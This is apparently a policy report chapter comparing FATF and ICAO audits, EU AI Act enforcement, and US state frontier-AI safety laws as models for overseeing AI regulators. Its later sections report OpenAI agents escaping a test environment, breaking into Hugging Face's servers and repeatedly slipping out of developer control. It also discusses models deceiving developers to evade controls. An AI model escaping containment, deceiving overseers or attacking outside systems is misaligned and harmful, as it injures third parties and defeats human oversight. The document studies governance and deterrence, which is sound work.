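There is fairly good evidence that listings hurt countries. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, International Monetary Fund, 2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. But the FATF does not choose countries at random. A government's loss of control over its banks may both frighten investors and cause it to fail its evaluation. The study used statistical controls to reduce this problem, but these cannot account for causes that nobody measured.

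Listing also seems to change laws. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that the threat of losing business with international banks led significantly more countries to make terrorist financing a crime. Her study measured changes in law, and the FATF's own grades give reason to doubt that enforcement kept pace.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested enforcement directly in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms that sell them, in 182 countries. International rules require such firms to identify their customers. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for none. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such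 as the United States, which had helped write them. Mentioning the FATF's rules in a random selection of the emails made the firms no more careful, but this doesn't show that evaluations are useless, since the experiment did not vary whether a country had been through one. The study shows that an outsider can measure compliance cheaply without asking the regulator.

In aviation, the link between audits and accidents is harder to establish. ICAO applies the lowest yearly rate of fatal accidents from 1975 to 1999 to the traffic of later years, and finds that far fewer fatal accidents happened than that rate would predict. But there is no comparison group of countries without audits, and aircraft, navigation and pilot training all improved over the same period. ICAO credits technology and other measures along with the audits.

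Comparing individual countries would not help much either, because fatal accidents are so rare. ICAO counted four worldwide in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures. At that rate, a country with 100,000 departures a year would have a fatal accident about once every 90 years. If bad oversight doubled the risk, it would have one about every 45 years, and nobody could detect the difference within an inspector's career. Death counts are even less reliable. In 2025 deaths rose from 296 to 387, mainly because one crash killed 260 people, even though fatal accidents fell from ten to four.

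ICAO also says that states tend to improve from one audit to the next. In 89 repeat audits since 2014, 50 scores rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15. This is weak evidence that audits make regulators better, since more than 40% of the scores fell. Later editions of the questions may also have been harder or easier than earlier ones.

### Old scores

The repeat audits show how quickly a score can go out of date. Scores rose or fell by about 18 points on average. A state that scored 75% several years ago could easily be at 57% or 93% today, but the old figure stays on the website until ICAO returns.

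ICAO carried out 20 activities under its audit programme in 2025, including follow-up checks, according to *USOAP Insight* (2026). At that pace, it would need almost ten years to reach each of its 193 members once. It chooses where to go partly by risk, but states can ask to delay a visit. Seven activities were postponed in 2025, compared with ten in the previous three years combined. ICAO can respond to a delay by demanding information and, if the answer is inadequate, may declare a safety concern. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took over the programme in 2026, sees a clear need to explore time limits for old results, but ICAO has not decided on any.

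The programme also identified 2,862 findings in 2025 and closed 985. Each full audit adds many findings at once, so one year's figures may exaggerate the problem. If the ratio persisted, though, auditors would be identifying failures much faster than governments were correcting them.

### Ticking boxes

Asking every state the same questions treats them alike, but it also lets them know exactly what to prepare. ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA* includes an expert group's recommendation to revise the questions so that together they would reflect a state's real ability to oversee safety and would create less paperwork. In 2026 ICAO trained more than 110 auditors to distinguish a process that exists on paper from one that people use. The training covered new questions about how states oversee airlines' own safety management, an area where it is especially easy to mistake a thick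 manual for a working system.

ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* found the programme's procedures well designed and effectively implemented. This suggests that auditors follow their instructions, but it is little evidence that states with high scores are safer, which the internal audit did not aim to assess.

### Power and poverty

Governments judge one another in the FATF, and some have openly taken advantage of this. In 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the grey list. Pakistan did have failures to correct, and the FATF removed it from the list in 2022 after it completed its plans for correcting them. But remarks like his make it easier for a listed government to tell its citizens that the process is political.

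Powerful countries seem to run less risk from poor grades. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States the lowest possible effectiveness grade on the hidden ownership of companies, but better grades in other areas kept the country well clear of the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners to the government, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies from it. A small country that depended on foreign banks would have found it much harder to undo such a correction.

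Poor countries have the opposite problem, because they may fail an audit they want to pass. ICAO found that 45% of states could not attract and keep enough qualified staff, partly because airlines and other employers pay better. If Europe then bans such a country's airlines, the government may lose some of the income it needs to hire inspectors. Six states, among them Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, have no score because ICAO has never audited them.

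Both organisations have tried to soften this. ICAO encourages small states to share inspectors through regional bodies. It now also offers to assess those bodies, although the assessment is voluntary and the bodies have to pay for it. The FATF changed its listing rules in 2024 to concentrate on richer countries and those with large financial sectors. It now considers the least developed countries mainly when they pose a significant risk, and gives them longer to improve before any listing.

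### Few hosts and fast models

Trager and colleagues think existing models of civilian regulation could work for frontier AI, and parts of them probably could. A certifier could copy the FATF's separate grades for law and effectiveness from the start, so that a government could not hide weak enforcement behind a good statute. It could also copy ICAO's "significant safety concern". If a regulator let a developer keep offering a model that had failed a required test, the certifier could warn other governments at once instead of waiting to calculate a score.

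Audits could be much more frequent than in aviation because there are few frontier developers. An organisation that made 20 visits a year, as ICAO did in 2025, could audit each of five host countries four times a year. However, it would struggle to find independent auditors. ICAO had 114 auditors on its roster at the end of 2024, mostly on loan from governments, and it can send an auditor from Brazil to audit Canada, for example. In AI, many of the people able to judge a regulator's tests work for the developers or for the governments being audited. The organisation would also lack a large group of similar countries to compare a regulator with, so a score of 70% would mean less than it does in aviation.

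Frontier AI would need far quicker procedures than aviation's, because a developer would replace its models several times before an AI regulator completed the same process. In October 2021 an ICAO conference recommended bringing safety management fully into the ordinary audits. ICAO published the new questions at the end of 2024, and its auditors began using the ones about airlines' and other companies' systems in August 2026, almost five years after the recommendation. Corrections after an audit add more time. Nigeria's took two and a half years from audit to validation, which would be a good result in aviation.

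One way to shorten it would be to review legal powers and budgets in a full audit every few years and test enforcement continually. As in the shell-company experiment, the test could be covert. With a government's consent, an AI certifier could give that government's regulator a model with a hidden dangerous ability and see whether the regulator's evaluators found it. The certifier could repeat this with each new generation of models, without waiting for an accident or for the regulator to finish correcting its manuals.

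## The European Union's division of oversight between Brussels and national authorities

ICAO and the FATF rely on other governments to act on their findings. The European Union has more power over its members, because its laws bind them and its executive, the European Commission in Brussels, can take a government to court for failing to apply them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides supervision between national authorities and the Commission. Marcelin (2026) calls this a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament's research service.

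### Who supervises what

The AI Act distinguishes models from the systems that companies build with them. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while a program that uses it to rank job applicants is a system. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of agency that also removes unsafe toys from sale, supervise most systems.

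| What the rules cover | Who applies them | Who can correct that body |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office | EU Court of Justice |
| Systems from the model's own developer, or within very large online platforms | AI Office | EU Court of Justice |
| Most other systems | National market surveillance authorities | National courts and the Commission |
| High-risk systems that need outside assessment | Notified bodies (private certifiers) | National notifying authorities and the Commission |

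The heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices. Most of their makers will assess their own systems. Some biometric systems, such as face recognition, need outside assessment, as do products that already needed it under older laws. National authorities check systems that are already on the market. They can demand documents, data sets and source code, and must report to the European Commission every year, according to its *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

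### How notified bodies gain and lose their status

A certifier that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority in its own country, which examines the certifier's independence and competence. The authority then informs the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the certifier has an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other evidence. If anyone objects, the Commission decides whether the certifier may start work.

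*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, added a list of technologies to this procedure. A certifier must now specify, for example, whether it wants to assess systems that process images or systems that act as agents. This should make it harder for a certifier that understands X-ray software to certify systems outside its expertise.

A notifying authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the status of a notified body that no longer meets the requirements. The Commission must also investigate when it has reason to doubt a body's competence. It first asks the member state to act, and if the state does not, the Commission can withdraw the status itself. The body's clients can keep their certificates for nine months if their national authority finds no risk and another notified body takes over. This makes withdrawal a more credible threat, since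 the Commission can punish a bad body without immediately invalidating all its clients' certificates.

However, somebody has to become suspicious first, and in the EU's worst medical device case that took years. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits, and the company hid the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. The Court of Justice later ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the devices unless it had evidence of a problem.

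The EU responded with a stricter law on medical devices. It requires surprise audits of manufacturers, and experts from the Commission and other countries now help assess each certifier, or "notified body". The AI Act does not generally require such joint assessments. But the Omnibus lets certifiers apply under both laws at once with a single assessment, so foreign experts should still help assess those that certify medical AI.

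### When one country bans a system

The AI Act also has a procedure for disagreements between national authorities about a system. Suppose Denmark's authority finds that a German company's hiring software puts people's rights at risk. The authority gives the company at most 15 working days to fix the problem. If the company fails, Denmark can ban the software within its borders and must inform the Commission and the other states, which have three months to object.

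If Denmark bans a piece of software and nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and the other states must restrict the software too. If Germany objects, the Commission has six months from Denmark's notice to decide whether Denmark must lift the ban or every state must follow it.

This "safeguard procedure" protects companies from an authority that is too strict, but it does little about one that is too lenient. It starts only when an authority takes action, so a state that never investigates will not trigger it. The main remedy for leniency is that any other state can act against a system sold on its own market, which helps only if at least one authority has the staff and the will to investigate.

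National authorities meet in the European AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. They can discuss a weak authority there, but according to Marcelin the Board only advises and coordinates, so it cannot order that authority to improve.

### Late authorities and later rules

Member states had to name their market surveillance and notifying authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. A table updated in June 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, shows that nine of the 27 states had named both kinds of authority, 12 had made some progress and six had named neither. Three of the nine (Finland, Italy and Slovenia) named theirs through laws that took effect after the deadline, so at most six states met it in full.

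By November 2026, six states still had no authority and ten had made only provisional decisions, according to a Politico report relayed by 72news.ru. The six included Hungary, although the Future of Life Institute cites a Hungarian decree that names both authorities. In the spring, the European Commission's list of national contact points named only eight, three of them provisional. It left blanks for Denmark and Finland, which had already appointed theirs by law. These records conflict on whether some states had appointed a regulator, although adoption is supposed to be the easiest thing to check.

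The Commission can start an infringement procedure against a state that misses the deadline, and the case may end in the Court of Justice. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked it to do so in November, according to 72news.ru. He was still asking 15 months after the deadline, which suggests that the Commission was reluctant to confront so many governments at once.

The EU's Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes the postponement partly to the late appointment of national authorities and the late arrival of technical standards. The postponement made practical sense because the rules would have been difficult to enforce without regulators or standards. But it also spared governments some of the consequences of appointing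 their authorities late, which may weaken the next deadline.

The postponement did not affect the Act's bans on especially harmful practices, such as manipulative AI, or its duty to label deepfakes. Both have been enforceable since August 2026. A member state without an authority therefore has nobody to enforce them against the systems left to national supervision.

### What the Omnibus moved to Brussels

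The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole charge of systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model. This covers ChatGPT, for example, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. The AI Office also took over AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities kept oversight of several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, policing and the courts, and of AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

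For these systems, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can ask national authorities to carry out inspections for it, and it must tell a country's authority before banning a system from that country's market. A company that refuses an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

The AI Office's powers over models themselves do not include on-site inspections, but it may use what it finds on an inspection for any purpose under the AI Act. Inspectors who visit OpenAI's Dublin office to examine ChatGPT could therefore probably also use a document they find there about the underlying model. The law does not give them a right to enter OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

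A national authority that suspects that a centrally supervised system violates the rules can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office must answer within four months and give reasons if it refuses. This gives member states a modest check on Brussels, but it applies only to systems, not models.

The Omnibus also made the Commission responsible for the outside assessment of the high-risk systems it oversees. The Commission hires notified bodies to assess them and can dismiss a poor one immediately. The developer still pays the notified body directly, but if the Commission rather than the developer selects that body, the body would have much less reason to please the developer.

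### Developers' own risk frameworks

For frontier models, the Commission leaves much of the work to developers. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The AI Act does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

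A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, supplies some of the detail. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. Meta had not signed by May 2026.

A developer that signs the safety chapter writes a safety framework, in which it sets its own danger levels and tests. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a report on the tests and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Outside evaluators must usually test the model too, unless the developer shows the model is similar to one already found safe or cannot find qualified evaluators.

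The developer thus designs much of the assessment it undergoes and proposes the standard for passing. The AI Office can still reject the result, because the duty to reduce systemic risk comes from the Act, not the framework. A developer that followed a weak framework could therefore still break the law. California's law, by comparison, mainly holds developers to their own commitments. To enforce the Act's duty, the AI Office needs staff who can tell when a framework is weak.

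Signing also affects how closely the Commission checks a company. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that in its guidelines the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more requests for information. This gives developers a reason to sign and lets a small office concentrate on companies that have promised less. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed, so the most dangerous models may well come from signatories, in which case this would be a poor way to allocate checks.

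### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand a developer's technical documents and test results. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through a programming interface or to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. Before it asks for access to a model or requires such measures, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer uses a dialogue about measures to offer to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and take no further action.

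The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph. As a share of revenue, the maximum is at least 15 times New York's limit for a first violation. It also applies to a developer that withholds documents or refuses access to a model. If the maximum for those offences were lower, a developer with something to hide might choose to withhold the evidence and pay the smaller fine. (Christoph gives a limit of 1% for those offences, but that figure comes from the Act's rules on AI systems.)

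The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

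News reports often treated the two sets as one. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) linked the requests, which went to more than 30 companies, to recent hacking incidents involving AI models. If Mondaq is right, that figure mostly counts companies that had failed to publish a summary, and the number questioned about safety is not public.

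The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which may have confused some recipients. Under the Omnibus, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. Under the stricter rules for models, a developer that does not respond risks a fine.

According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Such dialogue may well reveal more than a questionnaire, but outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission asked these developers equally difficult questions.

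The Commission has taken a tougher tone in public. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies to its requests for information and had not named the recipients, according to Arab48. Such a request does not mean that the Commission has found a company in breach of the law.

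The AI Office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in reply to a question from a member of the European Parliament, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In a report, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, roughly four times the size of the safety unit. Forty people can read the frameworks of a handful of frontier developers, but they would have more trouble repeating the developers' tests on every new model.

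### Data protection and the dispute over Ireland

The EU had a strong reason not to leave oversight of frontier models to national authorities. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases against it. Google, Meta and TikTok have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission became the lead supervisor for much of the industry. These companies are also important employers and taxpayers in Ireland.

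Critics accused the Irish authority of being slow and lenient. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints against Meta's services on the day the GDPR took effect, and Ireland announced its decisions on Facebook and Instagram more than four and a half years later, in January 2023. In 2021 the European Parliament called on the Commission to start infringement proceedings against Ireland.

The GDPR's consistency mechanism can correct a lenient authority. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects their objections, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by a binding vote. In three large cases, the final fines were far higher than the Irish authority had proposed.

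| Case | Fine in Ireland's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, January 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Meta's data transfers to the US, May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

By January 2025, Ireland had imposed about €3.5 billion of the €5.9 billion in GDPR fines across Europe, more than any other country, according to the law firm DLA Piper. But the increases in these three cases account for at least €1.5 billion of Ireland's total. The Board also used the mechanism to tell Ireland to open a new investigation into Meta. Ireland sued the Board and lost in January 2025.

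The consistency mechanism therefore worked fairly well on the size of fines but badly on speed, because the other authorities could object only after Ireland had produced a draft. New procedural rules, which apply from 2027, will generally limit investigations to 12 or 15 months, with extensions for complex cases.

Under central supervision, an AI model developer cannot get a milder supervisor by moving its European office, and no single country's jobs depend as heavily on the decision. Christoph also expects central supervision to avoid the fragmentation that slowed the GDPR. Under the parts of the AI Act that national authorities enforce, any state can act against a system sold on its market without waiting for a lead authority, unlike under the GDPR.

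Centralised enforcement can also be slow. The Commission directly enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against the largest platforms. It opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. That was faster than Ireland's decision on Facebook, but frontier developers can release several generations of models in two years.

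### Who checks the Commission

If Ireland proposed too small a fine, other regulators could raise it, but no other regulator has that power over the AI Office. The AI Board can advise the Office but not overrule it. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but the company is likely to be the one appealing, and it will not ask for a larger fine. If the AI Office never opens a case, there may be no decision to appeal.

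The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, is the closest thing to an outside check on how the AI Office handles models. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The AI Office can respond by ordering an evaluation, but it does not have to. The Commission selects the panel's members. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so its independence has not yet been seriously tested.

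Ordinary citizens have even less influence, because the AI Office's public complaint form does not cover the rules on models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build on another firm's model have their own complaint channel, and employees can report violations anonymously. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when their own work requires it, but the four-month deadline for a reply does not apply to these requests.

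The Commission also has conflicting aims. It promotes European AI, including through a €30 billion plan for seven computing centres, and it manages trade relations with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the new powers are likely to add to existing tension with American companies. The Commission might be lenient with an American developer to avoid a trade dispute, or with a European one to help it catch up. Its leniency would apply in all 27 countries, whereas if one national regulator were lenient, another might still be strict.

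This arrangement is probably still better for frontier models than 27 separate supervisors, most of which could not afford the necessary experts. But the AI Office could make itself easier to check by publishing how many dialogues it holds with developers and what changes they produce, without revealing trade secrets. It could also let scientists from the panel repeat a random sample of its model evaluations and report to the European Parliament as well as the Commission. Finding enough scientists may be difficult. Christoph considers the pool of independent people qualified to evaluate frontier models even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

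## State laws that hold developers to their own safety frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315) under which a large developer must write and publish its own safety framework, and faces a fine if it does not follow that framework. State officials have much less power over what a framework contains than the EU's AI Office, which can reject one as too weak. Many developers were already writing such frameworks voluntarily, and Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn those promises into public accountability.

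### What the three laws require

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the other two states copied much of its text. New York's legislature had first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act. In November 2025, ARI praised that version for requiring reasonable safeguards and barring companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The final version, *S. 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), repeals the earlier text and contains neither requirement.

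All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

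The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, the safeguards those thresholds trigger, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. The table draws on the New York bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California statute in a database of AI laws.

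| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Report at each release | Risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators | Same | Same, in machine-readable form |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
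| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who work on these risks | None in the act | Yes, for staff who work on these risks |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
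| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model. But under all three laws these fines apply only to large developers, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue so far could ignore those duties without facing one. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definitions, including the one based on revenue.

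The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois are nearly identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois goes further by requiring an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates, but California's SB 53 requires one too. California's protection is stronger in one respect because, as Wilson Sonsini notes, it expressly lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover legal fees, while the Illinois act creates no private right to sue.

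### How a state could detect a breach

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test, before each release, whether the finished model can help someone make a biological weapon, and to add filters if the score is too high. The developer is in a hurry, so it tests only an early version, which passes, and releases the finished model without filters.

A state official would probably start with the report that the developer must publish by the day of release. If the report left out a test that the framework requires, anyone could find the omission by comparing the two documents. But if the report said that the model had passed, the official would have only the developer's word for it. The law prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements, but the state can punish a violation only after somebody discovers it. The developer may also redact trade secrets and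 anything whose publication would endanger security.

Incident reports would help only after something went wrong, and even then SB 53 might not require one. The law's definition of a reportable incident includes actual catastrophes, but it includes stolen or altered models and loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer initially decides whether an event meets this definition.

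The deadline also depends on what the company itself knows. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation. But it is not clear that either deadline would have started during the weeks in 2026 when OpenAI's engineers had seen their agents' unauthorised traffic but did not understand it.

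Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the office must agree to it. These summaries could reveal problems with models the public never sees, but they would not reveal the missing test in the example.

The engineer who ran the test could tell the attorney general. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but a skipped test is not in itself such an incident, and few outsiders would know about it. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the product team who noticed the problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

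The attorney general could then subpoena the test records, and they would probably show which version the developer had tested. But the attorney general needs some reason to ask for them. SB 53 gives no official the job of visiting developers or sampling their records, so a breach can go undetected however many reports the developer files.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 an outside group made an allegation against OpenAI by comparing its documents in this way. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and said in its published safety report that it was treating the model as "High capability" in cybersecurity. It called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

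The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), the group pointed out that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, as Fortune reported, and that it had clarified this in the model's safety report. But the safety report also says the model can take on long-running tasks involving research and tool use. OpenAI would supply the definition that determines whether this counts as long-range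 autonomy.

California does not appear to have announced any finding on the allegation. The dispute shows that outsiders can spot a possible breach from public documents, and also why it may be difficult to prove one. The company wrote the rule, and it explained what the rule meant in the same document that announced the release. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. If they treated safety frameworks the same way, developers would have a reason to write more precisely. (SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework.)

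### What California learned about the Hugging Face attack

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August and based their account on "public reporting". They noted that OpenAI had tested the agents without the classifiers it normally uses to block dangerous cyber activity.

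SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The attack would have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the definition describes, and lawyers could argue about whether they did. The public cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law.

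California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Department of Justice also asked anyone with information about this or similar incidents to come forward, which suggests that the state did not want to rely on the company alone for information.

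Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

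OpenAI disputes this account. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the attorney general. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the complaint is even roughly accurate, the state still knew mostly what OpenAI had chosen to disclose, even after a public incident, a subpoena and two months of investigation.

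In the suit, Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating California's Unfair Competition Law. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He may have turned to older laws partly because these remedies are larger than SB 53's fine.

### Whether the fine deters

The deterrence condition, p × d × L > G, requires the expected penalty to exceed the gain from a breach, G. Here p is the chance that the state checks a release, d is the chance that a check finds a breach if there is one, and L is the penalty. SB 53 caps L at $1 million per violation. If the state checks 40% of releases and finds half the breaches in them, the expected fine for a violation is at most $200,000.

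The fine applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, none of which would find $1 million hard to pay. A developer at that threshold earns $1 million in about 17 and a half hours, and one with annual revenue of $50 billion earns it in under 11 minutes. The cap does not rise with revenue, but the gain from an early release usually does, so the fine deters the largest developers least.

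Whether a fine deters a breach depends largely on how the court counts violations. Suppose a developer skips a test, releases a model a week early and earns an extra $2 million. If the court finds one violation, the fine is too small to deter the breach. If it counts the skipped test, the missing filters and the misleading report as three violations, the maximum fine is $3 million, which is enough to deter the breach if the state has more than a two-in-three chance of discovering it.

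The fine also gives developers only a weak reason to confess. Suppose a developer realises that a serious incident happened because it broke its own framework. Reporting the incident may cost it $1 million for the breach, while hiding it risks $2 million for the breach and the concealment together. With maximum fines, confessing is therefore cheaper only if the state has more than an even chance of finding out anyway. The incentive to confess is somewhat stronger in New York and Illinois. If a court there treated the concealment as a later violation, the developer would risk $4 million, so confessing would be cheaper if the state had more than a one-in-four chance of finding out.

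A developer has other reasons to comply, including bad publicity, the loss of cautious customers, and lawsuits like California's. If a court took away the profits from a breach, the developer's loss when caught (L) would grow with its gain from the breach (G). That alone would not be enough, because a developer that keeps its profits whenever it isn't caught would still gain on average. Detection probably matters more than a higher fine, at least until the fine is large enough for these companies to notice.

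### What Illinois's auditors will check

Illinois tries to improve detection by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in any state.

The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. But the developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

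The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks, and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. In the earlier example, an auditor who compared the dates of the biological test and the final training run would probably find the breach.

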